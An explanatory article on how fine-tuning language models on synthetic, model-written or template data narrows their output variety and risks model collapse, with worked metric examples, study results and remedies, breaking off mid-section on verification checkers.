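# How synthetic training data changes fine-tuned language models, and how to test for it

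## How models are fine-tuned on text written by models and templates

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as questions with good answers, conversations with a helpful agent, and problems with worked solutions. In the early 2020s, people still wrote most of these examples. Now other models write many of them, and more come from filling in the blanks in templates. Training examples that come from a model or a template are called synthetic data. The model that writes the examples is the generator, or teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

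Synthetic data are cheap and often make a model better at its task. They also reflect the generator's habits and the gaps in its coverage, which the model learns along with the task.

### Three kinds of further training

A language model turns a piece of text into a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. After "Your refund is on its", a model might put 0.9 on "way" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

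$$p_\theta(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts them so that the example responses become more probable. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation uses, gives the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

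The synthetic version keeps the original prompts and replaces the responses with a teacher's text. The formula gives each token in a stock opening phrase the same weight as each token in the facts that follow, and it has no term for truth or usefulness.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with which response is better. It trains the model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the other. Developers often first train a separate reward model to predict these labels, then use its scores to train the language model. Models can both write the responses and label them, and *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes large preference datasets made this way.

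In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has no example response to copy. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes about 1,000 banking tasks, such as unblocking a customer's credit card, in which software compares the final state of a database with the correct one.

### Where the examples come from

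Filling in templates is the oldest method. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "My {device} has shown {error} since {day}", and a program fills the slots from lists or records. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a film review with a sentiment label became an instruction with an answer. Their model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from task types left out of its training. A version trained on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, did much worse when given instructions at test time. This suggests that performance depends a good deal on how closely the training text resembles the text the model is given in use.

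*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to invent new tasks, starting from 175 written by people. At each step, the team showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and asked for more. GPT-3 then wrote matching inputs and answers. The researchers added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one (a score from 0 to 1 for words shared in the same order) was below 0.7. This produced 52,445 instructions. One author checked a sample of 200 examples and found only 54% valid in every field, but fine-tuning on the data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human annotations. When GPT-3 had to invent inputs for a grammar checker, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences, so the team had it choose the label first and then write an input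 to fit.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reused the 175 seeds with a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and got 52,000 examples for under $500. Five of them blindly compared the small model trained on these examples with text-davinci-003, and the small model won 90 comparisons to 89. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. This shortness is an artefact, a feature of the training text that comes from the generator or template rather than the task.

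Alpaca is also a case of distillation, which means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs, whether plain answers or step-by-step reasoning. Full distillation reduces the difference between the two models' probability distributions at every token. Developers who pay for access to a teacher usually see only its text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that distillation then becomes ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the same questions with answers from different teachers. The best teacher scored 27.0 on the test, but its student was the weakest, at 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 and learned from a teacher that scored 23.9.

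Rewriting keeps the content of existing text and changes its form. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) released 486 billion tokens of rephrased text. Some methods use human-written text for half of each example. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, kept human-written web text as the response and had a model write an instruction that the text would answer. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned real user queries into about 18 million templates, filled them with content from documents, and required at least 80% of each answer to be excerpts from the source.

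A generator can also write whole documents from scratch. *It's All Training* (2026) compared a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text with identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The synthetic-text model scored 11 to 17 points higher, even after the others were fine-tuned. These are small models, though, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It does find synthetic data effective for fine-tuning.

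The amount of real content in each training example may matter more than whether the example is called synthetic. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) examines models that extract brain-haemorrhage findings from radiology reports. An open model fine-tuned on 2,000 distilled examples matched GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned on generated data did not beat the untuned model at any dataset size, even though the generator was given real reports as examples. The rarest classes had only five or six test cases, too few to show whether missing rare cases caused this result.

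By 2026, developers who publish their training recipes routinely fine-tune on synthetic text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes its SFT data as mostly synthetic. The model Kimi K3 wrote solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote competition programs. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) drew their SFT corpus mainly from the Nemotron datasets, so they reused text that NVIDIA had generated. The synthetic share at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is harder to know because, as Stanford HAI notes, they no longer disclose even the size of the training data for several of their largest models.

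### A support assistant, from seed prompt to help page

Suppose a broadband company fine-tunes an open model on 20,000 generated dialogues to make an assistant for its help page. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a similar method, in which language models simulated the user, the agent and the tools, and a judge model filtered out conversations where any of them acted against its goals.

The engineers begin with the seed prompt "Write a conversation between a customer and a support agent about {problem}. The customer is {mood}." They list 40 problems and five moods, and attach a dozen sample dialogues. The data can already differ from real use at this step, because real customers have problems that aren't on the list, have two problems at once, or can't name their problem.

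The generator then writes 30,000 dialogues. The customers in them spell correctly and answer the question they are asked. The account lookup always returns a tidy record, whereas the real one sometimes times out. The agent opens a third of the conversations with "I completely understand your frustration". Asking for more dialogues may not add variety. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) reports very limited variation over repeated rounds when a model wrote new prompts from a simple request with a few examples.

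Software then removes broken dialogues and near-copies, a judge model removes dialogues in which the agent breaks company policy, and 20,000 remain. Such a judge gives low scores to muddled exchanges in which the customer gives up, so these are removed too, although the help page gets hundreds of them a week. Filters also catch only what somebody has thought to look for, so habits that nobody notices stay in the data. NVIDIA's audits for *Nemotron 3 Nano* found teacher models whose answers sided with particular political entities, and the team wrote keyword rules for phrases such as "our nation".

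In every training dialogue, the generator wrote the agent's earlier turns, but on the help page the student has to continue from its own, mistakes included. Van Duijn and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias and warn that it compounds over long interactions. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and a teacher scores each token. Nemotron 3.5 Super's training included a stage of this.

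The deployed model runs behind the help page with standing instructions that the customer never sees, a search over help articles, a live account tool, and serving software that cuts old messages when a conversation grows long. The training dialogues contained no help articles and never ran past twelve turns. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* avoided this sort of mismatch for a financial agent by keeping the tools identical through data generation, training and evaluation. If the company later trains the next version on this model's answers, it starts a loop that can end in model collapse, in which the range of outputs shrinks over successive generations of models.

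### Measuring surprise and variety

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. SFT minimizes this loss on its training responses, so it lowers their perplexity by design. Developers also use perplexity to filter data, discarding text to which a reference model assigns low probability. This can remove text written by real people, such as a customer's misspelt complaint.

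Variety is a property of a set of texts, so it needs other measures. An example of such a set is three replies from the support assistant: "I have issued your refund", "I have cancelled your order" and "please restart the router".

Self-BLEU measures lexical diversity, or variety of wording. BLEU scores a text by the share of its word sequences that also occur in some reference texts, taking the geometric mean over sequence lengths (usually one to four words) and penalising texts that are too short. Self-BLEU lets each output be scored against all the others:

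$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big).$$

We compare the replies using single words and two-word sequences. Each of the first two replies shares 3 of its 5 words and 1 of its 4 word pairs with the other, so each scores $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.25}\approx 0.39$. The third shares nothing and scores 0. Self-BLEU is the average of the three scores, 0.26. Higher values mean more repetition.

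For semantic diversity, or variety of meaning, an embedding model first turns each text into a vector $e_i$, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. The mean pairwise cosine distance is

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

If the first two replies have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the third has a similarity of 0 with both, the pairwise distances are 0.2, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.73.

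The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. Put them in a matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/N$, and compute

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues in the example are 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07, which give a score of about 2.35, so the three replies are about as varied as 2.35 wholly unrelated ones. The score would be 1 if the three replies were identical and 3 if they were wholly unrelated.

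These measures can disagree. "I have issued your refund" and "the money is on its way back" share no words, so Self-BLEU scores the pair as perfectly varied, while a good embedding model places them close together. Van Duijn and colleagues add that wording and embedding measures can both miss important repetition, such as the same pattern of reasoning in texts that look different on the surface.

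### Testing the data, the model and the system

The broadband company can look for faults in the data, the model alone, or the whole system. Before any training, it can compute the Vendi score of the 20,000 dialogues or count their opening phrases. It can test the model alone on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, such as 500 support questions with agreed answers. It can also run an end-to-end test of the whole system that customers use, including the instructions, search, tools and serving software. Deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with the new model's answers, serves a related purpose.

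Data tests take the least compute because they need no training run. But a dataset can pass checks for diversity and correctness and still fail to improve the student model, or even harm it. For this reason, van Duijn and colleagues treat such checks as a supplement to testing the trained model.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools and feeds the results back. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, one fine-tuned model solved 71.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, under a harness called OpenHands, but 48.4% under another called Codex. The OpenHands figure comes from a separate evaluation, which may account for some of the gap, but scores under the other five harnesses, including Codex, still ranged from 48.4% to 59.8%. NVIDIA then added a training stage before the same fine-tuning, using mostly natural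 software-engineering text and a small share of agent transcripts from many harnesses. The Codex score rose to 61.8%, while the OpenHands score went to 71.9%, a change within the normal variation between runs. A developer who tested only under OpenHands would therefore have concluded that the extra training didn't help with this task.

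## The view that synthetic data narrows what a model says

A generator writes a narrower range of text than people do. It favors its most probable topics and phrasings, sampling settings cut off improbable ones, and filters remove examples that look odd. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the student model to match the remaining text as closely as possible. On this view, narrowing (a loss of variety compared with the model before training or with human text) is the ordinary result of fine-tuning on synthetic data, even when every example is correct. Better training increases the narrowing because the student fits the narrow dataset more closely. If the student later generates training data for another model, the losses build up.

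### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one support conversation in 1,000 is about a router that fails only when it rains. A conversation picked at random leaves this fault out with probability 0.999, so a sample of 1,000 independent conversations leaves it out with probability

$$(1-p)^n=0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If customers had 1,000 different problems, all equally rare, the sample would miss about 368 of them. The student's pre-training may still have covered wet routers, but its fine-tuning data contains no example of how the company's agent should handle one.

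A bigger sample solves this only if the generator mentions the fault as often as customers do. If it matches the customers' rate of one dialogue in 1,000, the probability that 20,000 dialogues all omit the fault is about two in a billion. If it mentions the fault in only one dialogue in 100,000, that probability is 82%. Sampling settings can remove the fault altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. A continuation that is always discarded never appears, however many dialogues the generator produces.

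The losses become permanent if each new model trains only on the previous model's output, since an item that drops out in one round can't come back. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, analyze the simplest case, in which every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data. The process always ends with a single item repeated forever, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original distribution. The paper calls the loss of rare items early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

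This can take a long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that an item occurring $\lambda$ times in a large original dataset survives $k$ rounds with a probability of about

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

After ten rounds, an item that occurred once has a 16% chance of remaining, and one that occurred ten times has an 82% chance. Common words and topics persist for a very long time.

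### How the spread shrinks

Quantities on a scale, such as the length of an answer, lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the next model learns from $n$ sampled lengths $x_i$ with average $\bar x$. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is

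$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

This is too small on average, because the sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

The left side has expected value $n\sigma^2$ and the last term has expected value $\sigma^2$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

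Every generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With 100 samples per generation, 100 generations leave $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ of it.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov et al. and Suresh et al. both prove that the variance in any single run goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one rise and one fall would leave $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

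Sampling error alone can't explain much narrowing in practice. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$. With 20,000 examples, ten generations of maximum likelihood remove about 0.05% of the expected variance. A biased generator narrows the output far more. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes probable tokens more probable. For a normal distribution, sampling at temperature $T$ multiplies the variance by $T$. At $T=0.9$, ten generations leave 35% of the variance, whatever the sample size. Language isn't normally distributed, but the comparison suggests looking more at how the generator's text differs from human text than at how much of it there is.

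### Early experiments on models in a loop

In work first circulated in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training set, the model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on. Each later model started from the version that had done best on the real articles, which should have limited the damage.

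Fine-tuning on real text had cut the model's perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues report that later models trained on no real text lost some of this performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The researchers also used the first model to score the later models' text. Over the generations, more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts, but the number of sequences it would never have produced also grew. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

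The loop therefore produced errors as well as less varied text, and perplexity does not separate the two. The generation method also contributed to the narrowing. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so even the first synthetic dataset was less varied than random samples from the same model would have been.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly over six generations of a larger model, OPT-350M, on three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from a short prompt. Each generation started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M. The first trained on human text, and each later one trained only on its predecessor's output. The table gives three of their measures, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means more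 varied. Wording is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, structure is how much sentences' grammatical trees differ, and meaning is the average distance between embeddings.

| Task | Measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
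| | Structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in all three tasks, while the range of meaning changed little. But much of the loss came before any synthetic training. In stories, the score for variety of wording was 26 points lower for the first model, which was trained on human stories, than for human writers. It fell by less than 6 more points over the five synthetic generations. Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks lose the most variety. Their figures support this for sentence structure, but variety of wording fell more in news and abstracts than in stories once synthetic training began. They also used much looser sampling settings for stories than for news, so the differences between tasks partly reflect those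 settings.

Two variations on the story task are relevant to what developers do. In one, the team discarded the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, and the decline became considerably steeper. Such filters tend to keep the most ordinary text. In the other, the team mixed some unseen human stories into each generation, which barely slowed the decline. Shumailov and colleagues had found a small share of real data much more helpful, but they measured perplexity, and a model can predict human text fairly well and still write with little variety. Both teams also discarded most or all of the earlier data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) instead tests keeping the original real data in the training set and adding each generation's synthetic data to them.

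### Narrowing after a single round

A developer who fine-tunes once on a teacher model's answers isn't repeating the process in a loop, so the view needs a different mechanism here. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. In two model families, larger base models (those with pre-training only) wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. Among the versions trained to follow instructions, the larger models wrote less varied stories. Prompts that asked for variety increased it, but not to the level of the base models.

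In the team's own training runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning data best had the least varied output, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. This is what the view predicts. Springer and colleagues explain it by splitting the distribution of answers into two parts:

$$P(y\mid x)=\int R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)\,dz.$$

Here $z$ is the content of an answer, such as a story about a shipwreck, $R$ is how often each kind of content comes up, and $Q$ is how the model writes it up. Developers usually want to change $Q$, but SFT also changes $R$. If most of the example stories are about forests, the student writes about forests.

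To test this, they pre-trained models to write a short description of the content before the text itself. During fine-tuning, they left the description out of the loss, so that the models learned how to write from the examples, but not what to write about. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap with the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. This result is good evidence that SFT carries over the content of its examples. But the argument applies to any dataset with a narrow range of content, including one written by people.

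Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) test this view in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using data that is certainly synthetic. Most of their nine models trained on the generated Alpaca examples or on a second instruction dataset, and the range of outputs narrowed. They argue that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of the variety it learned in pre-training. Each example shows only one next token at each position, and the standard loss treats every alternative as wrong, including the good ones. Their own loss, which puts more weight on tokens the model predicts poorly and discourages overconfidence, increased variety while keeping quality competitive. This result fits their explanation, but because the loss addresses both causes at once, it can't show how much each contributes.

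### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed variety through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the data and a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, from every stage. The 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, consist of one base model and three lines of descent from it:

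- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate reward model, came next, followed by reinforcement learning. The study covers a checkpoint from each stage.
- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and contained no reasoning traces.
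- RL-Zero is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, usually with 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and contested questions. The team removed the reasoning traces and scored only the final answers, using four metrics. The first counted distinct word sequences, corrected for length. The second was the mean cosine distance between embeddings, and the third was the Vendi score, which used the same embeddings, so those two aren't independent. For the fourth, a classifier judged whether one answer implied or contradicted another.

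The next table shows how semantic diversity, measured by cosine distance, changed at each stage. The changes are averaged over the 15 tasks and given in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct kept more at SFT and then lost it at DPO. The two lines ended close together, which suggests that broader SFT data delay the narrowing but do not necessarily prevent it. RL-Zero's 93% is less encouraging because these models had also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct.

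The outputs lost variety mostly in meaning. In stories, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model wrote much the same story in different words. The final Think model's wording became more varied on 10 of the 15 tasks and less varied mainly in mathematics and programming. Checking only for repeated phrases would have missed most of the change.

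Guo and colleagues found the reverse: wording became less varied, while variety in meaning stayed stable. This is probably because they compared outputs across a whole test set. Summaries of different news stories differ in meaning because the stories do, even if the model has only one way of summarizing each. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts couldn't add variety. Guo and colleagues also noticed that later generations became less coherent, and incoherent text can score as varied when measured with an embedding model.

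The comparison between two teachers and many sources has a serious confound. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety at that point, and the multi-source data raised this to 62%. Broad data may restore some lost variety, or further training on almost any different data might have had the same effect. The datasets also differ in content, since one contains long reasoning traces and the other contains short answers and calls to software tools. A clean test would train the base model separately on each dataset. The study shows that some synthetic data narrow a model more than others, but it has no comparison with human-written data because both lines learned from model-written answers.

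Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself caused the sameness. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer at once. They report that variety didn't return and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. Their figures for most tasks are consistent with this. Without reasoning, accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 to 32 points. Summarization is an exception, because the distance between summaries rose clearly on all three summarization tasks. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model. But the summaries also got worse. On that set, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it, so some of the added variety probably came from poor summarizing.

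### Separating lost errors from lost variety

Suppose an assistant answers a billing question 16 times. Eight answers are right, and they use two methods. The other eight are wrong in eight different ways. After fine-tuning, all 16 answers are right and use the same method. Most of the lost variety was error, and only the loss of the second method is real narrowing.

To separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of correct alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all 16 answers, and then between the correct ones alone. On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. The distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so the model had lost both.

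The team calculates that real narrowing makes up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. The share is 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on a set of short programming problems called MBPP, and under 10% on another called HumanEval. Dividing one drop by the other gives higher figures for Think, about 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP, so the ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the exact percentages. The method also needs at least two correct answers to a problem. The base model produces two mostly on easy problems, so its correct answers and Think's don't come from the same set of problems.

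The choice of metric matters for programs too. The team also compared the structure of correct MBPP programs directly. By this measure, the programs were much more alike in Think than in the base model, with an average difference of 0.59, down from 0.93.

### When sameness matters

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that researchers should decide what kind of variety a task needs before they measure it. Every answer to a customer who asks when a bill is due should give the same date, while answers to a mathematics problem might use different methods to reach the same result. Ratings from judge models that used such task-specific definitions correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of variety, compared with 0.81 for measures based on embeddings and 0.67 for those based on vocabulary. By this standard, an average over 15 tasks, like the 62% for Think, combines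 harmful and harmless losses of variety.

Narrowing measurably reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and picking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think is still the better model, but generating the other 15 answers used computing power for almost no gain. A fairer comparison uses models that start with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

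The same drawback appears when software can check each answer and one success is enough. On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of the problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%. Reinforcement learning also depends on varied attempts, because it can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes tries.

In creative work, the loss of variety hurts readers as a group. A judge model preferred the stories of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 unrelated ones, while 16 from either trained model were about as varied as 2.6. One person who asks for a single story is better off, but a teacher whose whole class asks for one gets many similar stories.

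Narrowing is harder to judge on contested questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns that when people hold diverse values, a model that gives uniform answers inevitably favors one part of the range. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and disputed topics, both Think and Instruct lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. But Karouzos and colleagues point out that their metrics can't identify which opinions disappeared. Sixteen answers about immigration could use very different examples and all reach the same conclusion, or share nearly every sentence and disagree about what the government should do.

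## The view that mixing, checking and varied sources prevent the damage

Most experiments that produce model collapse discard the real data after the first round of training, but developers rarely work this way. They keep their human-written text and add generated text to it, throw out generated examples that fail a check, and often use several generators. On this view, the damage comes from how generated text is used, and these ordinary precautions prevent it.

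### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares replacing data with keeping it in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear model predicts a number $y$ from $d$ inputs, and the true values of $y$ contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model learns from $T$ real examples. It then writes new values of $y$ for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that if each new batch replaces the last, the expected test error of the $n$th model (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

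$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If every batch stays in the training set, the error is instead

$$E_n^{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

When each new batch replaces the last, each model keeps all of the previous model's error and adds a new error of the same size. When batches accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted model $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. These terms sum to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the squared error is never more than about 64% higher than the first model's.

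With 10 inputs, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.10. The table shows the error for later models.

| Training data for each new model | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Latest model's output only, but $n$ times as much of it | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

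By the hundredth model, real examples make up only 1% of the accumulated data. In the second row, the error grows slowly but without limit, so volume alone isn't enough to prevent the damage.

The same team pre-trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on held-out stories rose at every model size and sampling temperature. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. A larger, fully synthetic dataset again slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. For image models, the error on photographs of faces still rose slowly when the images accumulated, and the generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

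Accumulating data limits error, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that it can't make successive models better. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyzes models that train on the original data plus text from the previous model, and suggests keeping the generated part considerably smaller than the original.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) finds eight definitions in 28 papers. Three are based on average error on real data: it increases at all, increases catastrophically, or increases without limit. Four are based on the model's outputs: their variance shrinks toward zero, rare cases disappear, whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, or the model produces things that the real data would never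 contain. The eighth is a change in how fast error falls as the dataset grows.

Two teams can therefore interpret the same graph differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator in a loop and saw its error double by the fifth generation, then level off. They called the increase collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* cites the plateau in the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

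*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) rejects averages over many hypothetical chains of models as a measure of collapse, because they offer little guidance to a developer who runs only one chain. It defines collapse as near-certainty that a single chain ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. By this definition, a chain that loses its variety has collapsed even if the average variance over many chains stays constant.

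Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't rise catastrophically or without limit if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. But they expect models to lose some rare cases, and say nobody knows how many or how fast. They add that researchers haven't worked out what accumulation does under the definitions of model collapse that concern variety. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper.

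A proof that average error stays bounded leaves a large gap in the reply to the narrowing view, because it gives almost no assurance about rare cases. Suppose a support assistant has an average loss of 1.00 on every kind of conversation, and then its loss doubles on the one conversation in 1,000 about routers that fail in the rain. Its overall average rises only to 1.001.

### Putting a checker in the loop

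Old data can limit the damage, but they don't tell the model anything new. A checker can, if it knows something that the model doesn't. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a loop in which a model generates examples, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on those accepted. In their linear version, the checker has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true parameters $\theta^\star$. It accepts an example when

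$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

that is, when $y$ is close enough to what the checker would have predicted. A smaller $r$ makes the checker stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

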